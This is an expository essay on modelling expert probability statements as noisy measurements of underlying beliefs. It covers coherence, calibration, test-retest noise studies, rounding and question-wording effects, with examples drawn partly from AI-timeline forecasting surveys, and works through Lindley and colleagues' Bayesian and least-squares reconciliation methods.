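# Expert Probabilities as Noisy Measurements, and Second-Order Distributions over Expert Beliefs

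## What does it mean to measure an expert's belief?

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to state probabilities for uncertain events, such as a pump failing in a flood, a candidate winning an election or an operation succeeding. In a formal exercise, the organisers choose and train the experts, give them all the same evidence and ask for probabilities with written reasons, sometimes over several rounds. For a one-off event, each expert gives a single number, called the stated probability.

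The analyst, meaning the person who models the expert's statements and draws conclusions from them, can take that number at face value or treat it as an imperfect measurement of the expert's underlying belief and try to infer that belief. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) set out the measurement view and a statistical model for it in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, a report that the Royal Statistical Society's journal published in 1979. Paaß (2013) turned the idea into an algorithm for many linked events in *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence*, a 1990 conference paper that went online in 2013. More recently, Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, treating experts' judgements as data, and remark that practitioners have rarely used such methods.

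### Belief as a quantity

The probability a person gives to an outcome of a particular election or operation is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly they expect that outcome given what they know. It isn't a long-run frequency, because the event happens only once. A degree of belief can be interpreted as a fair price for a bet. If someone's degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.7, they consider 70 cents a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

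Lindley and his co-authors compare the mind with a ruler or a pan balance. A pan balance shows only which of two objects is heavier. We can assign numbers to weights because these comparisons follow a pattern: if x outweighs y, then x and z together outweigh y and z together. Degrees of belief should follow the same pattern. Anyone who thinks horse A is more likely to win a race than horse B should also think "A or C wins" is more likely than "B or C wins". If a person's comparisons also satisfy a few more axioms of this kind, they determine a numerical probability for each event. An investigator can ask for the comparisons directly, or infer them from choices between gambles, as Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proposed in founding the theory of subjective probability.

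### Coherence, and a surveyor's problem

The probabilities people state often break the rules of probability. Lindley and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who gives 0.4 for rain on day one, 0.8 for rain on day two if it rains on day one, and 0.2 for rain on both days. The multiplication rule requires 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for rain on both days, so the three numbers are inconsistent.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) give an exact definition: a list of numbers for a list of events is coherent if some probability distribution assigns every event its listed number. For instance, if "warm and rainy" gets 0.3 and "cold and rainy" gets 0.2, "rainy" must get 0.5.

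Incoherence would cost the weather forecaster money if the stated numbers were prices. A bettor could arrange three trades:

- The forecaster sells, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if both days are wet.
- The forecaster buys, for 32 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if day one is wet.
- The forecaster buys, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if both days are wet and refunds the 80 cents if day one is dry.

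Each price matches one of the forecaster's own probabilities, yet the forecaster loses 12 cents whether day one is dry, only day one is wet, or both days are wet. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

None of this shows which number is wrong. The forecaster could raise the 0.2 to 0.32, cut the 0.8 to 0.5, cut the 0.4 to 0.25, or shift all three a little. Savage complained in 1954 that the theory offers no guidance on which change to make. He noted that people give up the opinions they feel unsure of and keep the ones they feel sure of, but that nobody had made "sure" and "unsure" precise. The instrument view offers a way to do so by treating an unsure opinion as one with a large measurement error.

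Surveyors face a similar problem. Suppose a surveyor measures the angles of a triangular field as 59, 62 and 61 degrees. These add up to 182, but the angles of a triangle must add up to 180. A surveyor who trusts the three readings equally subtracts two thirds of a degree from each. If one reading was taken through fog, it should be corrected more than the others. The surveyor uses geometry both to detect errors in the measurements and to reduce them, and Lindley and colleagues want to use the laws of probability in the same way for beliefs.

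A surveyor can also locate a point more accurately by taking bearings on it from several places. Similarly, an expert can estimate the same probability in different ways. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a major energy crisis in the next decade at 0.6. The same expert gives a probability of 0.2 for an oil embargo, 0.9 for a crisis if there is an embargo, and 0.4 for a crisis if there is none. Those answers imply a crisis probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. If each estimate draws on some information that the other lacks, a compromise between 0.6 and 0.50 should be more reliable than either.

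Measurements of belief are harder to repeat than a surveyor's. A surveyor who doubts an angle can measure it again, and the average of ten independent readings typically has about a third of the error of a single reading. An expert who is asked the same question twice is likely to remember the first answer and the reasoning behind it, so the second answer is hardly independent. The expert's belief can also change between the two questions. And while the distance between two hilltops exists whether or not anyone measures it, it is disputable whether an expert who gives incoherent probabilities has a coherent belief behind them. Lindley and colleagues assume only that the expert has one "in some sense".

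### Noise, bias and calibration

Measurement noise is the random difference between the probability an expert states and the expert's underlying belief. For example, a doctor might have an underlying belief of 0.70 that a patient has appendicitis. If the doctor could judge the case five times, with no memory of the earlier judgments, the answers might be 0.60, 0.75, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.65. They average 0.70, and their scatter around 0.70 is noise.

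Bias is error that tends in the same direction across judgements. Lindley and colleagues describe a meteorologist who often states a 2/3 chance of rain, though it rains on only half of those days. Averaging more of these forecasts would not remove the bias. But a listener who knows the meteorologist's record can correct for it by treating a stated 2/3 as 1/2, so the forecasts are still useful.

The meteorologist fails a test of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them happen. Lindley and colleagues attribute the meteorologist's failure to misuse of the probability scale, but the weather record alone cannot establish that. The meteorologist may really expect too much rain, or may hold sound beliefs and put them into numbers badly. A calibration record reflects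 the combined effect of any gap between the world and the belief and any gap between the belief and the statement.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to the base rate. The Brier score reflects this difference between calibration and knowledge. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Saying 0.3 every day scores 0.21 in the long run, while an equally well-calibrated colleague who says 0.1 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half scores 0.17.

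The Brier score rewards honesty too. A person who believes p and states q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. With a belief of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 0.9 gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Proper rules also penalise incoherence, by a theorem of Predd and others that Hess and Levine report: for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Take a forecaster who gives 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain. Replacing these with 0.65 and 0.35 improves the average score from 0.125 to 0.1225 if it rains, and from 0.425 to 0.4225 if it stays dry.

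Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, a review of surveys of economic forecasters, point out that respondents may have motives other than a good score, such as making sure that the outcome falls well inside the range they called likely. A number given for that reason is a distorted measurement of the expert's belief, and the distortion may not be random.

### From a statement to a distribution

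To infer an expert's belief from a stated probability, the analyst has to specify how large the errors might be. This is awkward on the probability scale, where an error of 0.05 is minor at 0.50 but could push 0.98 past 1. Analysts therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper or lower limit. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 have log-odds of −1.39, 0, 1.39 and 4.60. An error of half a unit in either direction spans 0.38 to 0.62 around a belief of 0.5, but only 0.92 to 0.97 around a belief of 0.95. Lindley and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume errors of constant size on this scale, because people assess very high and very low probabilities more precisely, in absolute terms, than middling ones.

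The size of the error also varies with the question. Most people will say the probability of heads on a coin flip is 0.5, however long they think about it. But their probability that a thumbtack will land on its head can vary widely depending on how they think about the problem. Statisticians express this as precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. Precision is high for the coin answer and low for the thumbtack answer.

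The analyst writes these judgements down as a measurement distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible statement, given each possible underlying belief. The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each belief is, given what the expert said. For each possible belief, the analyst multiplies the prior (the probability of that belief before hearing the statement) by the likelihood (the probability of the statement if the expert holds that belief), then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

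Suppose an expert says 0.8 and, for simplicity, the analyst considers only three possible underlying beliefs. The priors and likelihoods here are invented.

| Underlying belief | Prior | Likelihood of the statement "0.8" | Prior × likelihood | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.46 |

The last column is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. Its average is 0.74, somewhat below what the expert said, because the analyst had expected a belief near 0.7 and thinks the expert could easily overshoot. The result depends on the analyst's two sets of assumptions as much as on the expert's answer. Several statements that ought to cohere would give the analyst some evidence for checking these assumptions, which a single statement cannot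 provide.

### Three meanings of "second-order distribution"

The table describes uncertainty about what one expert believes. This is the main subject here, and "second-order distribution" without a qualifier will refer to a distribution of this kind. But writers also use the term, or the same mathematics, for two other things.

One kind of second-order uncertainty is about an unknown frequency in the world. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a paper from the 1980s, describes a coin from a crooked gambler's basement. It has a 0.8 chance of being fair, a 0.1 chance of being biased to land heads 60 percent of the time, and a 0.1 chance of being biased to land heads 40 percent of the time. The average is 0.5, the same as for a coin from one's pocket, but the possible frequencies for the gambler's coin are spread around that average. Kyburg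 (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, also from the 1980s, gives a similar example of a die that may be loaded in various ways. In that example, the inner probabilities are physical facts about the die, and the outer ones are someone's degrees of belief about those facts.

The gambler's coin shows how much the two meanings can differ. If an expert gives a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss, the analyst may be almost certain that the expert believes exactly 0.5, even though the expert is quite unsure how the coin behaves. Tossing the coin a thousand times would show how often it lands heads, but not how accurately the expert had reported a belief. An analyst who mistook certainty about the expert's belief for knowledge of the coin would give those tosses too little weight.

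The remaining meaning is the spread of opinions across experts. It is the easiest of the three to observe because it takes only a list of answers, but it can be a poor substitute for other kinds of uncertainty. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), an article by economists at the New York Federal Reserve, tests one such substitution with a European Central Bank survey. Forecasters in the survey give a best guess for inflation and also assign probabilities to ranges of possible values. The differences between their guesses measure disagreement, and the spread of each forecaster's probabilities measures that forecaster's uncertainty. For one-year-ahead forecasts from 1999 to 2013, disagreement and average uncertainty had essentially zero correlation. After the financial crisis, the forecasters came back into rough agreement, but their average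 uncertainty stayed nearly 50 percent above its earlier level. Clements and colleagues found in 2022 that using disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty was still common practice.

The survey concerns forecasters' uncertainty about inflation, not an analyst's uncertainty about forecasters' beliefs, but the same mistake is possible in both cases. Five experts who have read the same briefing may all say 0.7, so their answers have zero spread, yet each may have an underlying belief of 0.6 or 0.8. Five others may report their beliefs accurately and still range from 0.2 to 0.9 because they disagree.

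## How much do stated probabilities vary at random?

The most direct way to measure the noise in stated probabilities is a test-retest study, in which the same person judges the same event more than once without learning anything new in between.

Wallsten and Budescu (1983), in *State of the Art---Encoding Subjective Probabilities*, reviewed methods of eliciting probabilities and argued that analysts can evaluate the probabilities as psychologists evaluate other mental measurements, by their reliability and validity. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain the difference between the two with faulty rulers. Bias is like a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which is reliable but not valid because it gives the same wrong answer every time. Noise is like an elastic rule that keeps changing length, which is neither reliable nor valid.

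Psychologists usually express reliability as the correlation, r, between answers on two occasions. If the noise is independent each time, r is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from real differences between beliefs. The standard deviation of the noise is then the standard deviation of the answers times √(1 − r). Suppose a person's probabilities for a set of events have a standard deviation of 0.25. A retest correlation of 0.84 implies noise of 0.10, and a correlation of 0.36 implies noise of 0.20. The same noise would give a higher correlation on a more varied set of events, so an analyst can't work out the size of the errors from the correlation alone.

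### Asking the same question three times

*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues) analyses four experiments in which people, mostly students at a British university, answered every question three times. They estimated the probability of some kind of weather on a random day in England in three of the experiments, and of one-off future events, such as an early general election, in the other. The questions covered single events, combinations of events and conditional probabilities. In the first experiment, each person made 120 judgements, three for each of 40 questions.

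The answers varied most when they averaged about 0.5 and least when they averaged close to 0 or 1. Sundh and colleagues summarise this pattern with an equation in which m is a person's average answer to a question:

variance = α + β × m(1 − m).

For the future events, α was −0.006 and β was 0.156. At an average answer of 0.5 the variance is therefore −0.006 + 0.156 × 0.25 = 0.033, and its square root, 0.18, is the standard deviation of the noise. The same calculation for all four experiments gives these values:

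| Questions | People | Noise at 0.5 | Noise at 0.8 | Noise at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, experiment 1 | 59 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Weather, experiment 2 | 84 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Weather, experiment 3 | 69 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Future events | 111 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

These errors are large. With noise of 0.18, two answers to the same question typically differ by about 0.2, so a person who says 0.4 the first time could easily say 0.6 the next. New information can't explain the changes in the weather experiments, because people don't learn much about the English climate while answering a questionnaire. Carelessness may explain some of them, since students answering a long list of repetitive questions have less reason to think hard than an engineer who must defend a probability in writing.

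Sundh and colleagues think most of the variation comes from the way people form a judgement. On their account, a person estimating the probability of rain recalls a few similar days, works out the proportion that were rainy, and moves it slightly towards 50% to allow for the small number of days. The next time, the person recalls different days, so the estimate can change. The results fit a sample of about three to seven instances per judgement. Six tosses of a fair coin often give two heads or four instead of three, and judgements based on six remembered cases will vary about as much.

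Other experiments show substantial variation within the same person. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, reports four experiments in which repeated judgements varied in much the same way as proportions in small random samples. *Variability in causal judgments* reports that, in a repeated-measures study of conditional probabilities, the amount of variation depended on the kind of inference people had to make. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that an expert's noise is the same for every question.

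Forecasters' accuracy scores can also be unreliable, but this is harder to interpret. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people recruited online a series of surveys about quantities such as the future exchange rate of the dollar against the rouble. In the probability format, people divided 100 percent among five ranges of values. In the quantile format, they gave the values that the outcome had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of falling at or below. Between the first and fifth surveys, people's accuracy scores correlated at 0.26 in the probability format and 0.58 in the quantile format.

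The correlation of 0.26 doesn't tell us how large the noise in a stated probability is. The two surveys swapped which questions used which format, so a person's two scores in the same format came from different sets of questions. The scores also depend on how events turn out. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues show that when a quantity ends up near its expected value, good and bad forecasters get similar scores in the probability format. In that case, the correlation could be low even if everyone's beliefs were steady.

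### Memory and news

People who remember their first answer can repeat it. Suppose an expert's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, but the expert remembers and repeats the earlier answer on half the questions. The average squared difference between the two sets of answers falls by half, and an analyst who doesn't know about the repetition will estimate the noise at 0.11. Mixing the repeated questions into a long list of others makes the first answers harder to remember. Waiting several months would help too, but by then the expert may have good reasons for a different answer.

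The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a change in forecasts after a long interval. In summer 2025, the institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panellists gave a probability for each level of a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade" and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. When 264 of them answered again nine months later, the average expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

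Of the 264 panellists, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15 percent rose and 11 percent fell by more than that. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 points. If every change were noise, each answer would have an error of about 0.6 points, since the difference between two noisy answers varies more than either one. This is an upper limit, because AI advanced quickly over those months and some panellists surely changed their minds for good reasons. Those whose forecasts fell while the average rose may have been inconsistent, or they may have interpreted the same news differently.

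### What incoherent answers reveal

An analyst who can't repeat a question can ask for several probabilities that should be consistent with each other. Suppose an engineer gives a 0.7 chance that a bridge will survive a flood and later a 0.4 chance that it will fail. The answers add up to 1.1 instead of 1. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.14, so an excess of 0.1 is not unusual.

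With many such pairs, the analyst can separate bias from noise. If the sums average 1.1, the engineer is biased toward overstating the chance of whatever event the question mentions. The scatter of the sums around their average comes from noise, and dividing its standard deviation by √2 gives the noise in a single answer. But this method can miss a lot of error, because some errors leave the sum at 1. An engineer who remembers saying 0.7 will work out that the other answer should be 0.3, and a vivid memory of a collapsed bridge may lower one answer and raise the other by the same amount.

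Conditional probabilities provide a similar check. The weather forecaster imagined by Lindley and his co-authors gave rain on both days a probability 0.12 lower than the other two answers, 0.4 and 0.8, imply. If each answer has an error of 0.1, the standard deviation of this gap is

√[(0.8 × 0.1)² + (0.4 × 0.1)² + 0.1²] = 0.13,

so a gap of 0.12 is about what an analyst should expect. If each answer had an error of only 0.02, the standard deviation would be 0.027, and noise would be a poor explanation for so large a gap.

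Noise can even make people break simpler rules, such as the rule that "cold and rainy" can't be more likely than "rainy". Giving "cold and rainy" the higher probability is called the conjunction fallacy. Suppose someone's underlying beliefs are 0.25 for "cold and rainy" and 0.35 for "rainy", and each answer has independent noise of 0.18. They will commit the fallacy about a third of the time. The Dublin thesis found that the variation in its experiments was easily large enough to produce this fallacy, and that people's level of variation reliably predicted how often they committed it.

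Experts give incoherent answers too, though Wright and colleagues found only a few studies of this. In one, professional restaurant managers broke the addition rule when judging the probable causes of a restaurant's failure. In another, self-rated snooker experts were more coherent than self-rated novices when judging the chance that at least one of two events would happen.

Some incoherence comes from misunderstanding probability rather than from noise. Wright and colleagues cite a review of the medical literature on diagnosing breast cancer from X-rays, which found that physicians misunderstood how conditional probabilities relate to the overall probability of cancer. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have cancer, and that the X-ray detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy patients. The chance of cancer after a positive X-ray is then 0.008/(0.008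 + 0.099), or about 7 percent. A physician who confuses this with the detection rate will say 80 percent, and will probably say it again next week, so an analyst would be wrong to treat that answer as a noisy reading of 7 percent.

It is also unclear how well an analyst can judge forecasters by their coherence. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. In two earlier studies, Wright and colleagues found no relationship between people's coherence and their calibration. Both findings could be right, because accuracy also depends on how much a forecaster knows, and people who understand probability well may also follow the news closely.

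### Round numbers

People seldom state probabilities as precise as 0.63. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics in a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. Forty-nine percent of the forecasts were multiples of 0.10, and another 25 percent were other multiples of 0.05.

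Rounding differs from the noise in the student experiments because the same belief always gives the same rounded answer. If someone rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.7 could stand for anything from 0.65 to 0.75. If beliefs are spread evenly over that range, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of 0.03, much less than the noise of 0.17 to 0.26 that students showed near 0.5. Rounding can also hide noise in a retest, because an expert whose judgement shifts from 0.68 to 0.72 will say 0.7 both times.

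Rounding causes more trouble at the ends of the scale. In the tournament, 19 percent of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. These have infinite log-odds, so an analyst who models errors on the log-odds scale can't use them directly. One solution is to treat a stated 0 as meaning a belief below 0.005 or 0.025, depending on how finely the forecaster usually rounds.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carried any information. They divided the scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. With seven bins, about the number of phrases American intelligence agencies use for probabilities, scores worsened by an average of 1.9 percent. With three bins they worsened by 11.8 percent, and with two by 31.4 percent. Superforecasters' scores worsened by 40 percent with seven bins and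 236 percent with three.

Much of the superforecasters' loss in accuracy came from forecasts near 0 and 1, where percentage changes can mislead. Replacing 0.02 with 0.07 for an event that doesn't happen raises the Brier score only from 0.0004 to 0.0049, yet that makes it about 12 times as large. For forecasts between 0.43 and 0.56, rounding to the seven bins worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 1.8 percent.

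Rounding forecasts into bins can lose information even when a single forecast can be off by much more than the width of a bin. Suppose many forecasts of 0.60 and 0.70 are all rounded to 0.65. If the events happen 60 and 70 percent of the time, rounding makes the forecasts worse. If both groups of events happen 65 percent of the time, the difference between the forecasts was pure noise, and rounding improves them. Rounding makes no difference when the events happen 62.5 and 67.5 percent of the time, because then half of the difference between the forecasts is real. The results therefore suggest that more than half of the typical difference between forecasts in the same bin was real.

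A finer scale may help ordinary respondents less. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments*, published in 1996, compared a scale from 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales and found the rating scales just as reliable.

### The wording of the question

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey on when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents were given fixed years and estimated the probability that such AI would exist by each. Others were given fixed probabilities, such as 50 percent, and estimated how many years it would take to reach them. The 50 percent point was 34 years away in the first group's forecasts and 17 years away in the second's.

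If the chance of success is the same every year until it happens, a forecast that reaches 50 percent after 34 years gives 29 percent after 17 years, when the other group's forecast reaches 50 percent. On this rough calculation, changing the wording moves the probability for that date by 0.21, slightly more than the noise in the students' answers about future events.

The effect has gone in the same direction each time, so by the usual definition it is a bias rather than random variation. AI Impacts (2017) had already found it in a 2016 survey of AI experts and among online workers who were not experts. Nobody knows which format is closer to the respondents' beliefs, or whether they had settled beliefs before they read the question, so an analyst can't simply subtract the error from one set of answers.

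An analyst who has answers in only one format can use a wider measurement distribution to allow for the unknown size and direction of the error due to wording. But everyone who reads the same wording shares that error. Averaging 1,000 people's answers reduces independent noise of 0.18 to less than 0.01 but leaves a shared error of 0.1 unchanged. An analyst who treats the effect of wording as separate noise in each answer will be far too confident in the average.

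The description of the event can matter even more than the choice between years and probabilities. The 2023 survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the median date for this was more than 69 years after the median for high-level machine intelligence. Yet machines that can do every task in a job better and more cheaply than people could presumably do the job too. Random slips by individuals would not separate the medians of two large groups by decades. Respondents may have interpreted the questions differently, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of other obstacles.

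In a newer survey, from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute split the question in two. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year they would expect this if it happened. The experts' median answers were 80 percent and 2050. If an expert gave both answers and meant 2050 as an even-odds date, they imply a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance by 2050. Asking that expert directly for the chance by 2050 would show how much the answer depends on how the question is asked.

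### How large an error can an analyst defend?

Paaß assumed errors of 0.1 to 0.2. If those are standard deviations on the probability scale, they are reasonable for beliefs near 0.5, where the students' noise was 0.17 to 0.26. Experts who have studied the evidence and written down their reasons probably vary less than the students did. For beliefs near 0 or 1, the assumed errors are too large, since even the students' noise was only 0.07 to 0.09 at 0.9.

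The constant error in log-odds that Lindley and his co-authors suggested fits better. Dividing a small error in a probability p by p(1 − p) converts it roughly into log-odds. The students' noise for future events is then 0.73, 0.86 and 1.0 at probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. It isn't quite constant, but it varies much less than on the probability scale. Sundh and colleagues also note that models with noise in log-odds can imitate the pattern in their data if the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.8.

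For a quick answer from an unpractised person, an analyst could therefore defend a standard deviation of about 0.8 in log-odds. For a trained expert who has had time to think, half that seems reasonable, though this is a guess and not a measurement. The two values have these effects:

| Underlying belief | Range of one standard deviation, noise 0.4 | Range of one standard deviation, noise 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
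| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.90 to 0.98 |

The tournament data put a loose upper limit on the noise in skilled forecasters' probabilities. On any one question, the average Brier score is at least the variance of the forecasts. Superforecasters' median score across questions was 0.032, so on half the questions the standard deviation of their forecasts was at most 0.18. That figure includes real disagreement and changes in response to news, so the noise was presumably well below it. But the superforecasters were confident and right on most of these questions, so we can infer little from them about noise near 0.5.

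An analyst with access to the expert can get at least a rough estimate of that expert's noise by repeating a few questions in the middle of a long session, or by asking for probabilities that should be consistent with each other. Either is better than borrowing a figure from students. If neither is possible, the analyst can run the calculation with noise levels of both 0.4 and 0.8. If the two results lead to different decisions, the decision depends on the expert's unmeasured noise.

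## How can a belief be estimated from incoherent statements?

An analyst who knows roughly how noisy an expert's answers are can estimate the beliefs behind them, even when the answers conflict. The laws of probability link those beliefs, so an answer about one event is also evidence of what the expert believes about the others. The model of Lindley and colleagues uses this evidence, and it starts with how a single statement arises.

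### The three parts of the model

Suppose a doctor has to judge whether a patient with abdominal pain has appendicitis. The analyst needs to specify three things:

- the probability of appendicitis, as the analyst sees it before the doctor speaks
- what the doctor is likely to believe if the patient has appendicitis, and what the doctor is likely to believe if the pain has another cause
- what the doctor is likely to say, given each possible belief, which is the measurement distribution

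The distribution of beliefs describes the doctor's skill at diagnosis, and the measurement distribution describes how accurately the doctor puts beliefs into numbers. A doctor can be skilled at diagnosis but inaccurate at putting beliefs into numbers, or the reverse.

Lindley and colleagues assume that an expert's statement depends on the world only through the expert's belief. If a doctor's belief is 0.7, the chance of hearing "0.8" is the same whether or not the appendix is inflamed. This is reasonable if the errors come from clumsiness with numbers, but it can fail when someone has a stake in the answer. Suppose a manufacturer puts more pressure on its engineers when a design really is defective. If two engineers each believe their design has a 0.2 chance of failing, the one whose design is defective is then more likely to say 0.05.

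This assumption matters most in what Lindley and colleagues call the external approach, where the analyst wants to know whether the event will happen. In their internal approach, the analyst wants to know only what the expert believes, which requires the measurement distribution and a prior over the expert's beliefs. The analyst can derive the prior from the other two parts of the model or assess it directly. The expert can also act as the analyst, by noticing a conflict between two answers and working through it with pencil and paper.

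### One statement

Let b be the underlying belief and s the statement, both in log-odds. The model uses normal distributions (bell curves), which suit log-odds because both have no upper or lower limit.

Lindley and colleagues work through an example with these assumptions:

- The analyst gives the event an even chance.
- If the event is going to happen, the expert's belief has a mean of μ = 1 and a standard deviation of τ = 1. If it isn't, the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is the same.
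- The statement equals the belief plus noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5.

A log-odds of 1 is a probability of 0.73, so this expert is informative but far from infallible. The noise is also substantial, since within two standard deviations the expert can state a belief of 0.5 as anything from 0.27 to 0.73.

Imagine first that the analyst somehow knew the event would happen. There would then be two pieces of evidence about b: the expected belief μ, with variance τ², and the statement s, with variance σ². For normal distributions, Bayes' theorem averages the two in proportion to their precision:

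estimate of b = ws + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The statement has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4 and the expected belief has a precision of 1, so w = 0.8. If the analyst knew that the event would not happen, −μ would replace μ. The analyst knows neither, and so weights the two cases by c, the probability that the event will happen given what the expert said:

estimate of b = ws + (1 − w)[cμ − (1 − c)μ].

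Now the expert says 0.82, which is 1.5 in log-odds. The expert is about 11 times as likely to say this if the event will happen as if it won't, so c, the analyst's own probability for the event, is 0.92. The estimate of the expert's belief is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (0.92 − 0.08) = 1.37 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.80.

The analyst also gets a second-order distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.46 in log-odds. The range within one standard deviation of the estimate is 0.71 to 0.86, so the uncertainty about the belief is much larger than the correction from 0.82 to 0.80.

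The correction is small because the expert's beliefs vary by much more than the noise. If the noise is 0.8, as suggested earlier for a quick answer from an unpractised person, the weight on the statement falls to 0.61 and the estimate falls to 0.77.

### An event and its complement

With only one statement, the analyst depends heavily on the prior. A second statement about the same event can be compared with the first. Suppose the expert gives 0.6 to an event and 0.3 to its complement, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The second answer implies a probability of 0.7 for the event. In log-odds, the two answers for the event are 0.41 and 0.85. If they are equally noisy and the prior is much more spread out than the noise, the estimate is their average, 0.63, which is a probability of 0.65.

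Averaging two independent errors halves the variance. With noise of 0.2, the range of two standard deviations is 0.50 to 0.69 around the first answer and 0.59 to 0.71 around the reconciled value.

The gain disappears if the expert simply subtracts the first answer from 1 to get the second.

Another weakness of the formula is that the precision it gives doesn't depend on how badly the answers conflict. If the expert had given the complement a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the formula would still have doubled the precision. The analyst therefore has to check separately whether the assumed noise could explain the conflict, as with the engineer's answers about the bridge. Under the assumed noise, the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the actual difference of 0.44 is unremarkable, but an answer of 0.03 would make the difference nearly 11 standard deviations.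 In that case the analyst should suspect that the expert misheard the question or that the assumed noise is far too small.

### Least squares

When an expert answers many questions, specifying a full prior over all the beliefs is hard work. Lindley and colleagues simplify matters with a flat prior, which treats all coherent sets of beliefs as equally probable before the expert speaks. If the errors are normal, independent and equally large, the second-order distribution is then proportional to

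exp[−Σ(s − b)²/2σ²],

where the sum runs over all the statements and b takes only coherent values. This expression is largest when the sum of squared differences is smallest. The best estimate is therefore the coherent set of beliefs closest to the statements, which statisticians call a least-squares estimate. The surveyor's equal corrections to the angles of the triangle are an example.

Lindley and colleagues apply the method to a person's probabilities for the cause of their own death. The five answers add up to 0.83, so the method must distribute the missing 0.17 among them. If the errors are equally large on the probability scale, each answer rises by 0.17/5 = 0.034. If they are equally large on the log-odds scale, the correction to an answer p is roughly proportional to p²(1 − p)², so most of the 0.17 goes to the larger answers.

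| Cause of death | Stated probability | Equal errors in probability | Equal errors in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Stroke | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Other natural | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Unnatural | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

The analyst can also give each answer its own variance. Each correction is then proportional to that variance, so the opinions that Savage called unsure move the most. To find the variances, Lindley and colleagues asked the person for a range around each answer and treated its width as proportional to the standard deviation. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, similarly suggest assessing how far the person's judgement might shift after further thought. They stress that coherence alone can't replace an assessment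 of this kind.

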